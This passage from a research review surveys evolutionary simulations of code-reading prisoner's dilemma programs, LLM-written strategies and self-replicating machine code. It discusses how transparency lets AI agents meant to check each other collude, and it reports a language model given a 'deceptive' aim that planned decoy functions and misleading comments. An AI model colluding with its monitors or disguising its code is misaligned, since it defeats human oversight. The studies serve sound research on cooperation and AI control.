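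If DupocBot can predict DBot and EBot, it cooperates with them and earns 2 against each instead of 3. Its average payoff in an equal mixture falls from 1.88 to 1.63, level with TitForTatBot. Under this assumption, 95.9% of the 1,000 populations reached full cooperation, and the other 41 were still in full defection at the end. Duclaux and colleagues also found two further equilibria with partial cooperation, but no population settled at either.

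They conclude that the fully cooperative group is unchanged, but their payoffs imply that it shrinks. In the mixture of two thirds CooperateBots and one third DupocBots, an EBot would now earn 3 from each CooperateBot and 2 from each DupocBot, an average of 2.67. The residents earn 2, so EBots would invade, and the mixture is no longer an equilibrium.

Under this assumption, EBot exploits CooperateBot and cooperates with DupocBot, as PrudentBot does, so CooperateBots can't drift freely among DupocBots. But TitForTatBots defect against anything that exploits CooperateBot, as ProtectorBot did earlier, and EBot loses a point each time it cooperates with them. EBots therefore invade only if CooperateBots are more than three times as common as TitForTatBots. The rest of the fully cooperative group survives.

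### When programs know less about each other

So far, each program has received the exact identity of its opponent. Duclaux and colleagues also study partial transparency, in which a program receives only a belief about its opponent, in the form of a probability for each program in the library. The belief gives more weight to programs that resemble the actual opponent.

They measure resemblance in two ways. Behavioural distance is the number of the eight opponents that two programs treat differently. Syntactic distance is the number of edits needed to turn the structure of one program's code into the other's, relative to the size of the larger one. The transparency level is the fraction of the initial uncertainty about the opponent's identity that the signal removes. At 0 the signal reveals nothing, and at 1 it identifies the opponent. At 0.5, the remaining uncertainty is about the same as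 in a choice between three equally likely programs.

To act on a belief, a program works out what it would do against each possible opponent and adds up the probabilities of the opponents it would cooperate with. It cooperates if the total is at least α, the caution parameter.

For example, DupocBot behaves most like TitForTatBot, OBot and CupodBot, and differs from each of them against two opponents. At a behavioural transparency of about 0.49, a program that meets a DupocBot assigns a probability of 63% to facing a DupocBot and 10% to facing each of the other three. If that program is also a DupocBot, it would cooperate with DupocBot, TitForTatBot and CooperateBot, whose probabilities add up to 74%. It therefore cooperates at a caution of 0.7 but defects at 0.8.

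For each level of caution, there is a lowest transparency at which full cooperation is an equilibrium:

| Caution | Behavioural signal | Syntactic signal |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| 0.6 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| 0.7 | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| 0.8 | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

With the behavioural signal and a caution of 0.8, every equilibrium at a transparency of 0.47 is mutual defection. At 0.48, a fully cooperative equilibrium appears, and every simulated population reaches it. The same kind of jump occurs at the other levels of caution. At a caution of 1, a program cooperates only if it is certain, but any signal short of full transparency leaves some probability on every program in the library, including DefectBot.

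Some abruptness is built into the model. Beliefs change gradually, but a program's move flips when a total crosses α, and eight programs allow only a limited number of flips. However, *Parametric Open Source Games* derives an exact threshold between defection and cooperation in a model where players adjust continuous parameters, so such a threshold doesn't require a finite list of programs.

Recomputing the beliefs at caution 0.8 shows that a population of TitForTatBots becomes a cooperative equilibrium between 0.47 and 0.48 because DupocBots start cooperating with TitForTatBots. At 0.47, a DupocBot that meets a TitForTatBot assigns slightly less than 80% probability to opponents it would cooperate with, so it defects and earns 3 while the TitForTatBot cooperates. At 0.48, that probability is just above 80%, so the DupocBot cooperates and no program in the library can exploit TitForTatBots.

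OBots could exploit TitForTatBots under full transparency. But OBot differs from DefectBot only in how it treats CooperateBot, so at a transparency of 0.48 a TitForTatBot can't distinguish the two well enough and defects against both. DupocBots start to cooperate with their own copies only at about 0.58. At about 0.68, TitForTatBots can distinguish OBots from DefectBots well enough to cooperate with OBots, which then exploit them. More transparency therefore makes TitForTatBots less safe, even though the population as a whole can still cooperate.

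This also explains why the threshold rises so little between caution 0.7 and 0.8. At 0.7, TitForTatBots trust OBots too easily, so full cooperation is possible only once DupocBots cooperate with each other, at a transparency of about 0.44. The greater caution at 0.8 protects TitForTatBots from OBots and lets them support cooperation at a transparency of 0.48, well before DupocBots could.

Below the thresholds, populations nearly always end in mutual defection. The exceptions occur with the behavioural signal, at 0.03 for caution 0.7, from 0.13 to 0.15 for caution 0.8, and from 0.34 to 0.37 for caution 0.9. In these cases, CupodBot, DupocBot, EBot and TitForTatBot keep replacing each other indefinitely, and both players cooperate in about a fifth of encounters over the long run.

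Duclaux and colleagues use this model to study AI agents that are supposed to check one another, so mutual cooperation represents collusion and a high threshold is desirable. But there is a single threshold only under the default assumption about proof length. Under the alternative assumption, full cooperation is still possible at high transparency, but at the higher levels of caution it also appears in separate ranges of low transparency. Reducing transparency could then move agents from a gap between these ranges into a range where they can collude.

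### What the simulations leave out

The library contains no CliqueBot. Apart from the two trolls, every program tests its opponents by their behaviour, and the three survivors all cooperate with each other. Two groups with incompatible tests therefore can't form, and a population can't get stuck with the worse of two conventions. Full cooperation in all 1,000 runs is weak evidence about populations where authors have agreed on different signals or written programs that compare whole texts.

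Drawing the starting shares of eight programs at random very rarely produces a lopsided population. The chance that CooperateBots start with more than two thirds is (1/3)^7, or one in 2,187, so 1,000 draws will probably include no such population. DupocBots start below 1% in only about 7% of draws. A new kind of program normally starts with a single copy, so the simulations hardly test whether DupocBot could establish itself when new.

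The dynamics also include no mutation or random drift, so the share of CooperateBots cannot rise by chance above two thirds and allow DefectBots to invade, as it did among FairBots.

TitForTatBots provide a second way in, through OBots. Let c, t, f and o be the shares of CooperateBots, TitForTatBots, DupocBots and OBots. If there are no other programs, their payoffs are:

- CooperateBot: 2
- TitForTatBot: 2 − 3o
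- DupocBot: 2 − 2o
- OBot: 2c + 3t

Here, OBots cooperate only with CooperateBots, so an outbreak of OBots favours CooperateBots over the other two. With v = t/f and w = o/f, both w + v − 2 ln v and (c/f)v² stay constant during the outbreak.

Suppose drift has produced a population of 25% CooperateBots, 60% TitForTatBots and 15% DupocBots, and a trace of OBots appears. The OBots never exceed about 7% of the population. By the time they die out, CooperateBots have risen to 96%, and DupocBots have fallen to about 2%. A DefectBot that arrives then earns about 2.9, while the others earn 2. OBots therefore make the population vulnerable to defectors, even though they never harm a CooperateBot. The 1,000 runs could not show this, because they stop changing once the three cooperative programs have settled.

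The last omission is a payoff penalty for inspecting an opponent's source code, which would change the equilibria. Suppose proof search slightly lowers DupocBot's payoff, while CooperateBot has no such penalty. In every fully cooperative equilibrium, all opponents cooperate with both, so CooperateBot earns 2 and DupocBot earns slightly less. Players would therefore do better to replace their DupocBots with CooperateBots. But each of these equilibria needs at least one ninth DupocBots to keep DefectBots and OBots out, so no fully cooperative equilibrium remains, however small the penalty.

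DupocBot's proof search may take a fair amount of computation. The Lean proofs show that DupocBot cooperates with CooperateBot and with its own copies once its length limit is large enough, but they don't establish how large that is. A payoff table can leave out the computation that a program would need to run the search.

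## Populations of programs written by language models

People designed nearly all the code-reading programs described so far. Language models can now write such programs as well, so researchers can give a model an aim and see what it comes up with against an opponent that is also revising its code. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, did this with Kimi-K2, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. They then used replicator dynamics to find out which aims would spread. (Calculations are original unless they carry someone's name.)

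### Three aims and two games

Two copies of Kimi-K2 play against each other. Each writes a plan in English and turns it into a Python program. The two programs then play ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma with the usual payoffs, and each can read the other's source code during play. Afterwards, both models receive the results and their opponent's latest code, and they write new programs. A run consists of ten such cycles, and Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner carried out ten runs.

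The second game is the Coin Game, in which two players move around a small grid with one red and one blue coin. Each player owns a colour. Picking up any coin earns 1 point, but if the coin is the other player's colour, that player loses 2 points. Cooperating means leaving the other player's coins alone.

Each copy of the model had one of three aims:

- Payoff maximizers try to get the highest score they can and to defend it.
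- Cooperative payoff maximizers also want a high score, but their prompt tells them to get it as cooperatively as possible. They do not wish to deceive or harm the opponent, and they defend themselves if necessary.
- Deceptive payoff maximizers may mislead the opponent when it helps their score, for example through the way their code looks.

### Predicting what a program will do

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner first checked whether models can predict a program's behaviour from its code. Their benchmark, SPARC, takes 239 strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma from a public library. For each one, a model has to predict whether the strategy would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates.

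Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner tested twelve models from 2024 and 2025. The best, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right on 87.6% of the original programs and on 84.2% after they removed the comments and replaced the names in the code with meaningless strings. Kimi-K2 scored 86.7% and 83.0% when told to reason step by step. Programs that use random moves were harder to predict.

This accuracy would be enough to keep out ordinary defectors. If conditional cooperators misjudged 12% of their opponents at random, two of them would earn about 2.87 each when they met, while a DefectBot would earn 1.48 against them. But mistakes wouldn't be random in a population where defectors adapt. SPARC's strategies were not written to fool a reader, but a defector's author could look for code that the reader gets wrong, as Multicore did in the Darwin Game.

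SPARC's question is also easier than the one FairBot must answer. Because the opponent in SPARC's question always cooperates, the prediction never becomes circular, as it does when two FairBots meet. The correct answer is "yes" for both tit-for-tat and CooperateBot, so the answer doesn't show whether a program can defend itself. Several entrants in the 2013 contest relied on a similar test and ended up cooperating with programs that defected against them.

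### From reading code to reacting to moves

All three types generally scored highest against cooperative maximizers, which the other two types exploited only moderately. Deceptive maximizers did not do much better than their opponents. Payoff maximizers were the strongest type in the Coin Game, while in the prisoner's dilemma the ranking depended on which types were matched.

Another model, GPT-4o, compared each new program with the opponent's previous one and classified the response. Cooperative maximizers mostly defended themselves and sometimes copied their opponents. Deceptive maximizers made the most attempts at exploitation, and only they used feints with any frequency. GPT-4o also saw the English plans, which the opponent did not see, so its labels may reflect the plans more than what the programs did.

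One deceptive plan the model wrote for the Coin Game was to predict the opponent's next step and hide this behind a decoy function and misleading comments. But the finished program has neither the decoy nor any comments. It also appears to mix up the two colours, so it predicts that the opponent will chase the wrong coin.

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner measured how much the programs read by tracing where each one used its opponent's source code. In both games, programs used it most in the first cycle and much less afterwards. At the start, a model has no information about its opponent, so only its program can read the opponent's code. In later cycles, the model has the opponent's earlier code and results and can use them to write its next program. Only 9.9% of the later programs showed no reaction to the opponent's previous one.

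The models were therefore still responding to each other, but their programs relied more on the history of play. In the prisoner's dilemma, the programs became simpler as the models settled on variants of tit-for-tat. A program that stops reading its opponent's current code can't detect changes to it. In a one-shot game this would leave the program vulnerable to defection, but with ten rounds it can retaliate after the first defection. So the later programs were close to playing an ordinary repeated game, in which García and van Veelen found that no strategy is safe from indirect invasion.

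When asked, models can also write programs that compare source code. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner told pairs of DeepSeek-V3 models to write programs that cooperate with similar code, without letting the models coordinate. Over ten runs of 20 rounds, with no mimics present, the programs cooperated in 85.5% of their moves. After a round of mutual cooperation, they cooperated again 305 times out of 306. This looks like a more tolerant CliqueBot, but the prompt also suggested tit-for-tat as a fallback, which would produce the same pattern without comparing code.

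### Which aims spread

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner calculated each aim's average payoff against itself and against each of the other two, then used these payoffs in the replicator equation. In the Coin Game, payoff maximizers took over from every starting mix. In the prisoner's dilemma, a population of cooperative maximizers could be stable, and so could a population of deceptive ones, so the outcome depended on the starting mix.

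The cooperative population probably earned more than the deceptive one. It is stable only if cooperative maximizers earn at least as much from each other as deceptive maximizers earn from cooperative ones. Deceptive maximizers generally earned more from cooperative opponents than from each other. If both hold for the payoffs in the evolutionary analysis, a deceptive population is stuck at a lower payoff, like the clique with faulty code.

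However, the competing types are prompts, not programs. When cooperative maximizers spread, more agents receive the cooperative prompt, and the model writes new programs for them. Selection acts only on the average performance of a prompt's programs, so it can't favour the best of them or weed out the worst.

Whether programs or prompts reproduce can reverse the result. Suppose a cooperative prompt produces a CooperateBot three times out of four and a FairBot otherwise. If the programs reproduce, DefectBots peak at about half of the population and then die out, as in the earlier example with the same shares. If the prompt reproduces, its programs stay at three CooperateBots to one FairBot. DefectBots earn 4 on average against these programs, which earn only 3 against each other. Against DefectBots, the prompt's programs earn 0.25 on average, while DefectBots earn 1. The DefectBots therefore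 take over, although the programs and their payoffs are the same in both cases.

Averaging can also make cooperation look safer than it is, because a cooperative prompt can be stable even if the programs it produces would not form a stable population. If the prompt produces only one CooperateBot in four, a DefectBot earns 2 and can never invade. But if the programs reproduced individually, CooperateBots could drift past half of the population, and DefectBots could then invade.

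### The same idea without code reading

In *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate*, Willis, Du and colleagues (2025) ran a similar experiment in which programs could see only each other's moves. They asked GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet for aggressive, cooperative and neutral strategies, 25 of each for every style of prompt. GPT-4o converted them all into Python. Matches in the repeated prisoner's dilemma lasted 1,000 rounds, and a Moran process with 12 players determined which attitude took over.

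Here, too, the attitudes reproduced, rather than the individual strategies. For every match, a player drew one of its attitude's 25 strategies at random. Willis and colleagues chose this design to study the typical behaviour a prompt produces and to avoid selection among strategies within an attitude.

Two 2026 studies by Zúñiga Bolívar repeated the experiment with newer models and 500 runs per setting instead of 100. *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* tested GPT-5.4 Mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash. *Not a Monolith* then tested four Chinese models: DeepSeek V4 Pro, Qwen3-Max, GLM-5.1 and Kimi K2.5, a later version of the model that Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner used. Nobody seems to have repeated the code-reading experiment with newer models.

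The table shows how often the aggressive attitude took over. The ranges cover the different models and prompt styles, and "errors" means that each move had a 10% chance of being flipped:

| Starting population | No advantage | 2025 study | Four Western models, 2026 | Four Chinese models, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 of 12 aggressive | 33% | 4–19% | 2–27% | 1–23% |
| 4 of 12 aggressive, with errors | 33% | 15–37% | 14–40% | 25–44% |
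| 8 of 12 aggressive | 67% | 35–66% | 12–65% | 17–70% |
| 8 of 12 aggressive, with errors | 67% | 41–63% | 52–77% | 55–80% |

Without errors, aggression was nearly always at a disadvantage, in both newer and older models. The cooperative attitude won most often in 10 of 12 combinations of model and prompt for the Western models, but in only 6 of 12 for the Chinese models. This difference means little, because cooperative and neutral strategies almost always cooperate with each other. When Zúñiga Bolívar had a different model convert 8 of every 75 strategies into code, the count for the Chinese models rose from 6 to 9.

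Errors help aggressive strategies, and Willis and colleagues suggest this is because errors make it harder to tell an accident from an attempt at exploitation. A program that could read its opponent's code would have another way to tell the two apart.

The payoffs from the 2025 study also show how easily a second stable population can appear or disappear. With GPT-4o and the plainest prompt, aggressive strategies earned 1.81 per round from each other and 2.09 from cooperative ones. Cooperative strategies earned 1.55 from aggressive ones and 3.00 from each other. Both attitudes are therefore stable, and cooperative strategies need a share of about 22% to grow in a large population. In a population of 12 they need four players, since nobody plays against themselves. This fits the result for this prompt. When four of the 12 players were not aggressive, aggressive strategies took over the population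 66% of the time, almost exactly the two-thirds expected if neither attitude had an advantage.

When GPT-4o criticised and rewrote its strategies before coding them, the aggressive ones cooperated more. They earned 2.20 from each other, while cooperative strategies earned 2.53 from them, so the aggressive population was no longer stable. Yet when the population started evenly split, aggressive strategies took over slightly more often, in 19% of runs instead of 14%. The payoffs had moved closer together, which gives chance more influence in such a small population. The two stable populations that Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner found in the prisoner's dilemma may therefore also depend on how they worded their prompts.

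Results for pairs don't carry over to large groups. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) simulated 512 users who could copy the model and attitude of users with higher payoffs. Programs written by three small models played three group games in which individual and collective interests conflict. In groups of 64, 81–91% of users ended up with selfish prompts, and total payoffs were 4–23% of the way from the worst possible outcome to the best. In groups of four, 44–82% of users ended up with selfish prompts, and total payoffs were 57–91% of the way.

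In these games, each program saw only how many players had cooperated in the previous round, so it could not tell who had defected. Tit-for-tat can respond to a defector after it defects, and FairBot can do so beforehand by reading its code. Reading the other players' code would let a program in these games identify defectors, but the program would also need a way to punish one player without harming the rest of the group.

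### A model as the judge

*The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (Glass, 2026) replaces programs with short documents in English. A language model applies one player's document to the other player's to decide whether the first player shares a sum of money equally or takes all of it. Each pair plays in both roles. Receiving a share is worth about five times what it costs to give one.

Glass compared nine strategies, two of which resemble PrudentBot and ProtectorBot. "Cooperation coalition" shares only with strategies that are cooperative but not overly generous. "Chivalry" treats each opponent as that opponent would treat someone who always shares. Claude Opus 4.6 made the 81 decisions, and two other models agreed with 79 and 78 of them.

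Glass found two stable outcomes under strong selection. About 80% of 2,000 random starting populations ended with the coalition and two other conditional strategies at a third each, and unconditional sharers almost died out. In the remaining 20%, Chivalry and the unconditional sharers it protects survived, while the coalition almost disappeared. For Chivalry to survive, its initial share had to be at least roughly 10% plus 1.3 times the coalition's. This agrees with the earlier argument that a ProtectorBot can defeat a PrudentBot but is unlikely to become common enough to do so. Glass's equation is not the replicator equation, though, so the exact percentages may not carry over to it.

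The top scorer, "Mirror", shares with an opponent if and only if the opponent would share with it. When two Mirrors meet, mutual sharing and mutual taking are both consistent with their rules. Löb's theorem resolves this circularity for FairBots, but here the judge chose sharing. Glass attributes that choice to the judge rather than the strategy, so a different judge could make Mirror fail against its own copies.

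### Strategies that models already know

The prisoner's dilemma has an enormous literature, so a model may be repeating well-known strategies from its training data. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner acknowledge this possibility and point out that tit-for-tat is common in such data, while the Coin Game requires new strategies.

Qwen3-Max seems to have mostly repeated two textbook behaviours when asked 50 times for aggressive and cooperative strategies with the plainest prompt. Its aggressive strategies never cooperated. Its cooperative strategies always cooperated with each other, but cooperated with aggressive ones in only about one round in 1,000. Tit-for-tat plays this way against a player who always defects, and the payoffs of 0.999 and 1.004 per round match it exactly. A strategy that never forgives a defection would produce the same numbers.

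Disguising the game does not solve the problem. Willis and colleagues described it to the models as, for example, a trade negotiation, but the models still produced strategies from game theory. The disguise was also incomplete, because the models learned the actual rules before they adapted their plans to the game.

SPARC provides some evidence against simple recall, since accuracy fell only slightly when the names were removed. But the strategies come from a public library, and tit-for-tat is easy to recognise from its structure even if every variable has a meaningless name. The Coin Game results are also ambiguous. Cooperative maximizers did worse there, perhaps because the models had no familiar cooperative strategy to use. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner suggest instead that tit-for-tat is simple to program, while the Coin Game requires planning in space and time.

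*Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (2024), a study of a donation game, adds that a game may be more common in one model's training data than in another's. Differences between models might then reflect their exposure to the game. Willis and colleagues instead attribute the cooperative tendency to developers fine-tuning models to follow human values. If they are right, the tendency should carry over to unfamiliar games, whereas a memorised strategy might not.

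Whether a model invented tit-for-tat or reproduced it from its training data makes no difference to the payoffs. It matters more for stability, because a population's survival shows only that it can resist the mutants that have appeared so far. If models keep writing the same few strategies, a cooperative population may survive simply because no model has written the mimic or the unusual stepping stone that would undermine it.

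## Self-replicating machine code with an energy budget

In all the populations described so far, something outside the programs did the copying. The replicator equation, a Moran process or a tournament organiser turned scores into copies. Jha, Cicala and colleagues (2026), in *Tapes Together Strong*, remove that step. Their programs begin as random machine code and multiply only if they come to contain instructions that copy them. Copying uses up energy, and one of the available instructions takes energy from another program. (Calculations are original unless they carry someone's name.)

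### Programs that have to copy themselves

Ray's *Evolution, Ecology and Optimization of Digital Organisms* describes Tierra, a system in which self-copying programs compete for processor time, which serves as energy. Some programs evolve to exploit others for it. Tierra started from a self-copying program written by a person. In the later *Computational Life*, Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues (2024) started from random programs instead and gave them no score to maximize. They joined programs in random pairs, ran the combined code and separated the halves. In one very simple language, self-copying programs took over in 40% of runs within 16,000 rounds. Self-copying programs also appeared in the machine code of the Z80, an 8-bit microprocessor.

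Jha and colleagues use a modified Z80 and a population of 16,384 programs of 32 bytes each. In every round, or epoch, a program receives 24 units of energy, of which it can hold at most 255, and meets a random partner. The simulation joins the two into a 64-byte loop that both can read and overwrite. Each program has its own processor, which starts at the first byte of that program's code. Every instruction uses 1 unit of energy. If the two programs hold E₁ and E₂ units, the first executes the next instruction with probability E₁/(E₁ + E₂), so a program with twice its partner's energy runs twice as fast. The simulation then cuts the loop in half and returns both halves to the population with their remaining energy.

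A program reproduces by writing its own code over its partner's half, so each new copy replaces another program. Jha and colleagues note that an efficient self-copying program can be as short as 11 bytes, and they assume in their calculations that copying uses 11 units of energy. Copying can use more than this. In an encounter they print step by step, an evolved program uses 32 units to write its 32 bytes.

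### What stealing gains

The STEAL instruction removes an amount δ from the partner and gives the program that runs it only 80% of that. The rest is lost. Jha and colleagues call programs that run STEAL while copying themselves defectors, and the others cooperators. With an energy supply of ε = 24, a copying cost of L = 11 and a theft of δ = 16, a program's energy changes as follows:

| | Partner is a cooperator | Partner is a defector |
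|---|---|---|
| Cooperator | ε − L = 13 | ε − L − δ = −3 |
| Defector | ε − L + 0.8δ = 25.8 | ε − L − 0.2δ = 9.8 |

Stealing gains 12.8 units whatever the partner does, but two defectors end up with less than two cooperators do. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and if these numbers were payoffs in the replicator equation, defectors would take over.

Jha and colleagues simulated populations of programs for 6 million epochs, starting from random code, with random pairing and occasional mutations. Stealing stayed rare for every size of theft they tried, including when programs could set the size themselves.

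### Why stealing stays rare

Their explanation starts with the energy that each theft destroys. A pair with less energy runs more slowly. In their mathematical model, each instruction takes 1/(E₁ + E₂) units of time, and slower copying gives harmful mutations more time to occur. If the energy runs out before a defector has finished copying itself, it leaves a half-overwritten program instead of a new defector. Cooperators carry their unspent energy into later encounters, where it makes them run faster.

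Speed matters because a fast program can delete a defector's code while that code is still running. In the printed encounter, a cooperator with 200 units meets a defector with 157. The defector steals 16 units twice and overtakes it. But the cooperator has already overwritten the first STEAL instruction, so when the defector loops back there, the new bytes send it to an instruction that halts it. The cooperator then copies itself over the defector's entire half.

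Jha and colleagues also give a condition for starvation. If a defector steals with every write, each write uses 1 + 0.2δ units of the pair's energy, so the pair runs out before L writes if

2ε < L(1 + 0.2δ).

A pair starting with 24 units each has 48 in total. Eleven writes with thefts of 16 use 46.2 units, just under that total. With thefts of 32, they would use 81.4 units, and the defector would run out of energy during its seventh write.

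To test whether mutation was keeping stealing rare, they ran the simulation without mutation. They put working self-copying programs into 1% of a random population and, independently, the STEAL instruction into 1%. Defectors stayed below 20% of the population with either random or local pairing. Stealing dropped sharply, to an average of about 0.1, when the size of each theft increased from 16 to 32, as the starvation condition predicts.

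So stealing can stay limited without mutation, but this was not an invasion in the earlier sense of a rare type entering an established population, because the self-copying programs were rare at the start too. If the two ingredients were placed independently, only one or two of the 16,384 programs would have begun with both. Defectors never died out, so the result is closer to coexistence than to a population that keeps them out.

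A more serious problem is that the starvation condition assumes a defector takes δ with every write, however little its partner has left. A partner with 24 units can lose only 24, and a fifth of that, 4.8 units, is wasted in the theft. The pair would still have 43.2 units, more than enough for 11 writes. If a defector can take only what is there, one defector cannot starve a pair that had enough energy for two cooperators to copy themselves. Two defectors might, because they can steal the same energy back and forth and lose a fifth of it each time.

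A second experiment also counts against starvation as the main cause. Jha and colleagues varied the share of stolen energy that reaches the defector from 25% to 95%, and the size of the theft from 4 to 64. They shortened STEAL to a single byte, which made it easier to evolve and harder for mutation to break. By their condition, a defector that keeps 25% should starve at every theft size except the smallest, and one that keeps 95% should never starve. Yet defectors made up 21% of the population on average in the first case and 20% in the second. Larger thefts didn't consistently reduce them either:

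| Size of theft | 4 | 8 | 16 | 24 | 32 | 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average share of defectors | 11% | 17% | 31% | 8% | 23% | 30% |

Jha and colleagues conclude that inefficient stealing cannot explain the result by itself. Part of the explanation may be that theft gains little speed when programs have plenty of energy. If two programs hold 24 units each, stealing 16 raises the defector's chance of executing the next instruction from 50% to 82%. If both hold the maximum of 255, the same theft raises it only to 52%, and the defector has used a turn in which it could have copied itself.

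### Copying before or after the theft

Jha and colleagues themselves think the order of events is important, and they tested this in a much simpler model. Each of 1,000 agents always cooperates or always defects, and keeps its energy from one random meeting to the next. Two cooperators gain 2 units each, and two defectors lose 0.5 each. In a mixed pair, the defector gains 3.5 and the cooperator loses 2. One agent's strategy then replaces the other's, with a chance of winning proportional to its energy. The outcome depends on when this happens:

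- If the agents interact first and their new energies decide the winner, defectors take over. Starting from 10 units each, a defector ends up with 13.5 and a cooperator with 8, so the defector wins 63% of the time.
- If their energies decide the winner before they interact, but the copying happens afterwards, cooperators take over.
- If the copying comes first, cooperators also take over, because every agent then interacts with a copy of itself.

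When one strategy replaces another, the energy stays where it is, so in the second case the winning cooperator's new copy inherits the 3.5 units that the defector has just gained. Whichever strategy wins in a mixed pair therefore gains 1.5 units in total. A pair of cooperators gains 4 units and a pair of defectors loses 1, so cooperators have more energy for later contests.

Jha and colleagues then let agents inherit one of the three orderings along with their strategy. Cooperators took over when mutual defection reduced agents' energy or left it unchanged. When mutual defection increased agents' energy, cooperators still kept a substantial share of the population.

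Defectors win under the first ordering despite the same energy losses, which confirms that those losses are not enough to stop them. It is less clear which ordering the machine code resembles. A theft changes the programs' speeds immediately, while they are still copying, so at least part of the gain affects the current contest, as in the first ordering. Jha and colleagues leave open why their programs don't end up reproducing in a way that favours defectors.

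### Neighbours and uneven energy

In another set of runs, the programs were placed on a square grid and met only their four immediate neighbours. When every program received the same energy, stealing stayed rare both on and off the grid. The programs on the grid were much more alike, and their code scored about 2.8 standard deviations higher on a measure of complexity. That measure compares how varied the bytes are with how far the code can be compressed, and it is near zero for random bytes and high for many copies of one intricate program. Some of the difference may therefore come from neighbours sharing code.

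Local pairing mattered more when the energy supply depended on a program's location. With random pairing, the programs stayed simple and low in energy. On the grid, efficient self-copying programs first appeared in the high-energy areas and later spread to the others. The grid populations ended up about 9 standard deviations higher in energy and 3.5 higher in complexity. These measurements don't show whether defectors did better under random pairing, since a population can also be low in energy because its programs copy themselves inefficiently.

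Local pairing has also helped cooperators in simpler models. *Evolution of cooperation on scale-free networks under limited resources* (2014) reports that cooperators dominate under a wider range of conditions on a network than with random pairing.

### Other energy rules

Jha and colleagues chose the supply of 24 units after trying values from 12 to 64. With too little energy, programs ran out before they could copy themselves, and with too much, they didn't need each other. They also left out lossless stealing because it would only move energy around, so there would be no dilemma. They argue that scarce energy should slow computation, citing physical limits and chips that run more slowly when power is short. This makes some slowdown reasonable, but it doesn't determine the 20% loss or the supply.

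In one of their own tests, they wanted to check that programs were responding to selection for energy, and that STEAL wasn't simply an instruction that rarely evolved. They added a SHARE instruction, which transfers energy without loss, and gave new energy only to programs with less than 128 units. They compared populations in which the program with more energy ran first with populations in which the order was random. Programs stole and shared more when energy determined the order. With thefts fixed at 16, stealing spread through a large part of the population.

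Jha and colleagues take this as evidence that selection for energy drives what the programs do. It also means the same selection can favour stealing under a different rule. Here a theft may even add energy overall, because it destroys only 3.2 units, while a partner that drops below 128 qualifies for another 24.

Whose energy an instruction uses also matters. In a variant without STEAL, Jha and colleagues took the energy for each operation from the owner of the memory it used, regardless of which processor ran it. Some programs evolved to do their copying from inside the partner's half, which used the partner's energy. Jha and colleagues describe this as mutualistic, and it persisted almost only among neighbours. But it shows that programs can use a partner's energy without STEAL, so counting STEAL instructions may miss some exploitation.

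In simpler models of energy theft, limited energy can also restrain defectors, although not always for the same reason. Requejo and Camacho (2011), in *Coexistence of cooperators and defectors in well mixed populations*, studied agents that split in two once they had enough energy. Defectors spent a fixed amount of energy to attack a random victim. When they became too common, their victims had little left to steal, so the energy gained from an attack fell to the amount spent on it, and cooperators and defectors both survived. Their final proportions didn't depend on the total energy supply.

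The energy supply did matter in another model, from *Scarcity may promote cooperation in populations of simple agents* (Requejo and Camacho, 2013). The population size was constant, and each agent had either one unit of energy or none. A defector needed a unit to attack and lost it with probability q. Defectors took over when energy was plentiful. At q = 0.5, cooperators survived if attacks were more than about 7.6 times as frequent as deliveries of energy, because few defectors then had the energy to attack. Cooperators never took over completely. Neither model includes memory, recognition or evolving methods of copying, so energy limits can protect some cooperators without any of these.

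Jha and colleagues also made programs earn energy by doing sums. A program could solve its own problem by adding a constant to its input, or solve a joint problem by adding its partner's input to its own, which helped both. If both solved the joint problem, each earned 144 units, and if both solved their own, each earned 120. If they chose differently, the one that solved its own problem earned 168 and the other earned 48. The programs mostly solved the joint problem, and did so more often when they met only neighbours. However, the 255-unit limit on a program's energy weakens this dilemma. Ignoring the energy used by instructions, a program that already has 111 units reaches the limit with either 144 or 168, so it gains nothing from the larger reward. When programs had to find their own way to communicate their inputs, they solved the joint problem much less often.

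### Overwriting without judging

These programs have full access to each other's code, as in a program game, but a program that doesn't steal has not judged its partner worth cooperating with. The cooperator in the printed encounter executed no instructions that tested the defector's code, and it would have copied itself over another cooperator in the same way. Jha and colleagues acknowledge that cooperation here means only that a program leaves its partner's energy alone, not that it is harmless.

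In this respect, the cooperators are closer to CooperateBot than to FairBot, but unlike a CooperateBot, they can erase a defector before it finishes. A CliqueBot would need at least 32 instructions to compare its partner's 32 bytes one at a time, more than the 24 units of energy a program receives per epoch. In the earlier models, the modeller chose how much to subtract from FairBot's payoff for inspection. Here, inspection would use energy and time, and the partner could overwrite the program while it was still reading.

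Jha and colleagues still set how much energy each instruction uses and the rule for speed, but no formula fixes how many copies a program makes from a given amount of energy. That depends on how the program copies itself and on what its partner does in the meantime. In a closely related experiment, *Coevolution of self-replication and function in a digital primordial soup*, Cicala, Niklasson and colleagues (2026) also let copying evolve in Z80 code. They left less to the programs, because the simulation itself reduced a program's chance of meeting others according to how many steps it took to solve a mathematical task.

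In their experiments, the way programs copied themselves affected what else could evolve. The first self-copying programs used long chains of instructions that filled all 32 bytes. This left no room for anything else, so the number of solved tasks fell as these programs spread. Later ones used a single instruction that copies a whole block of memory, which left most of their bytes free. Cicala and colleagues found that these programs also survived mutation better and took over even when there were no tasks, though more slowly. Until shorter copying code evolves, programs have little room for a STEAL instruction or a test of the partner's code.

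## Whether population models describe deployed AI agents

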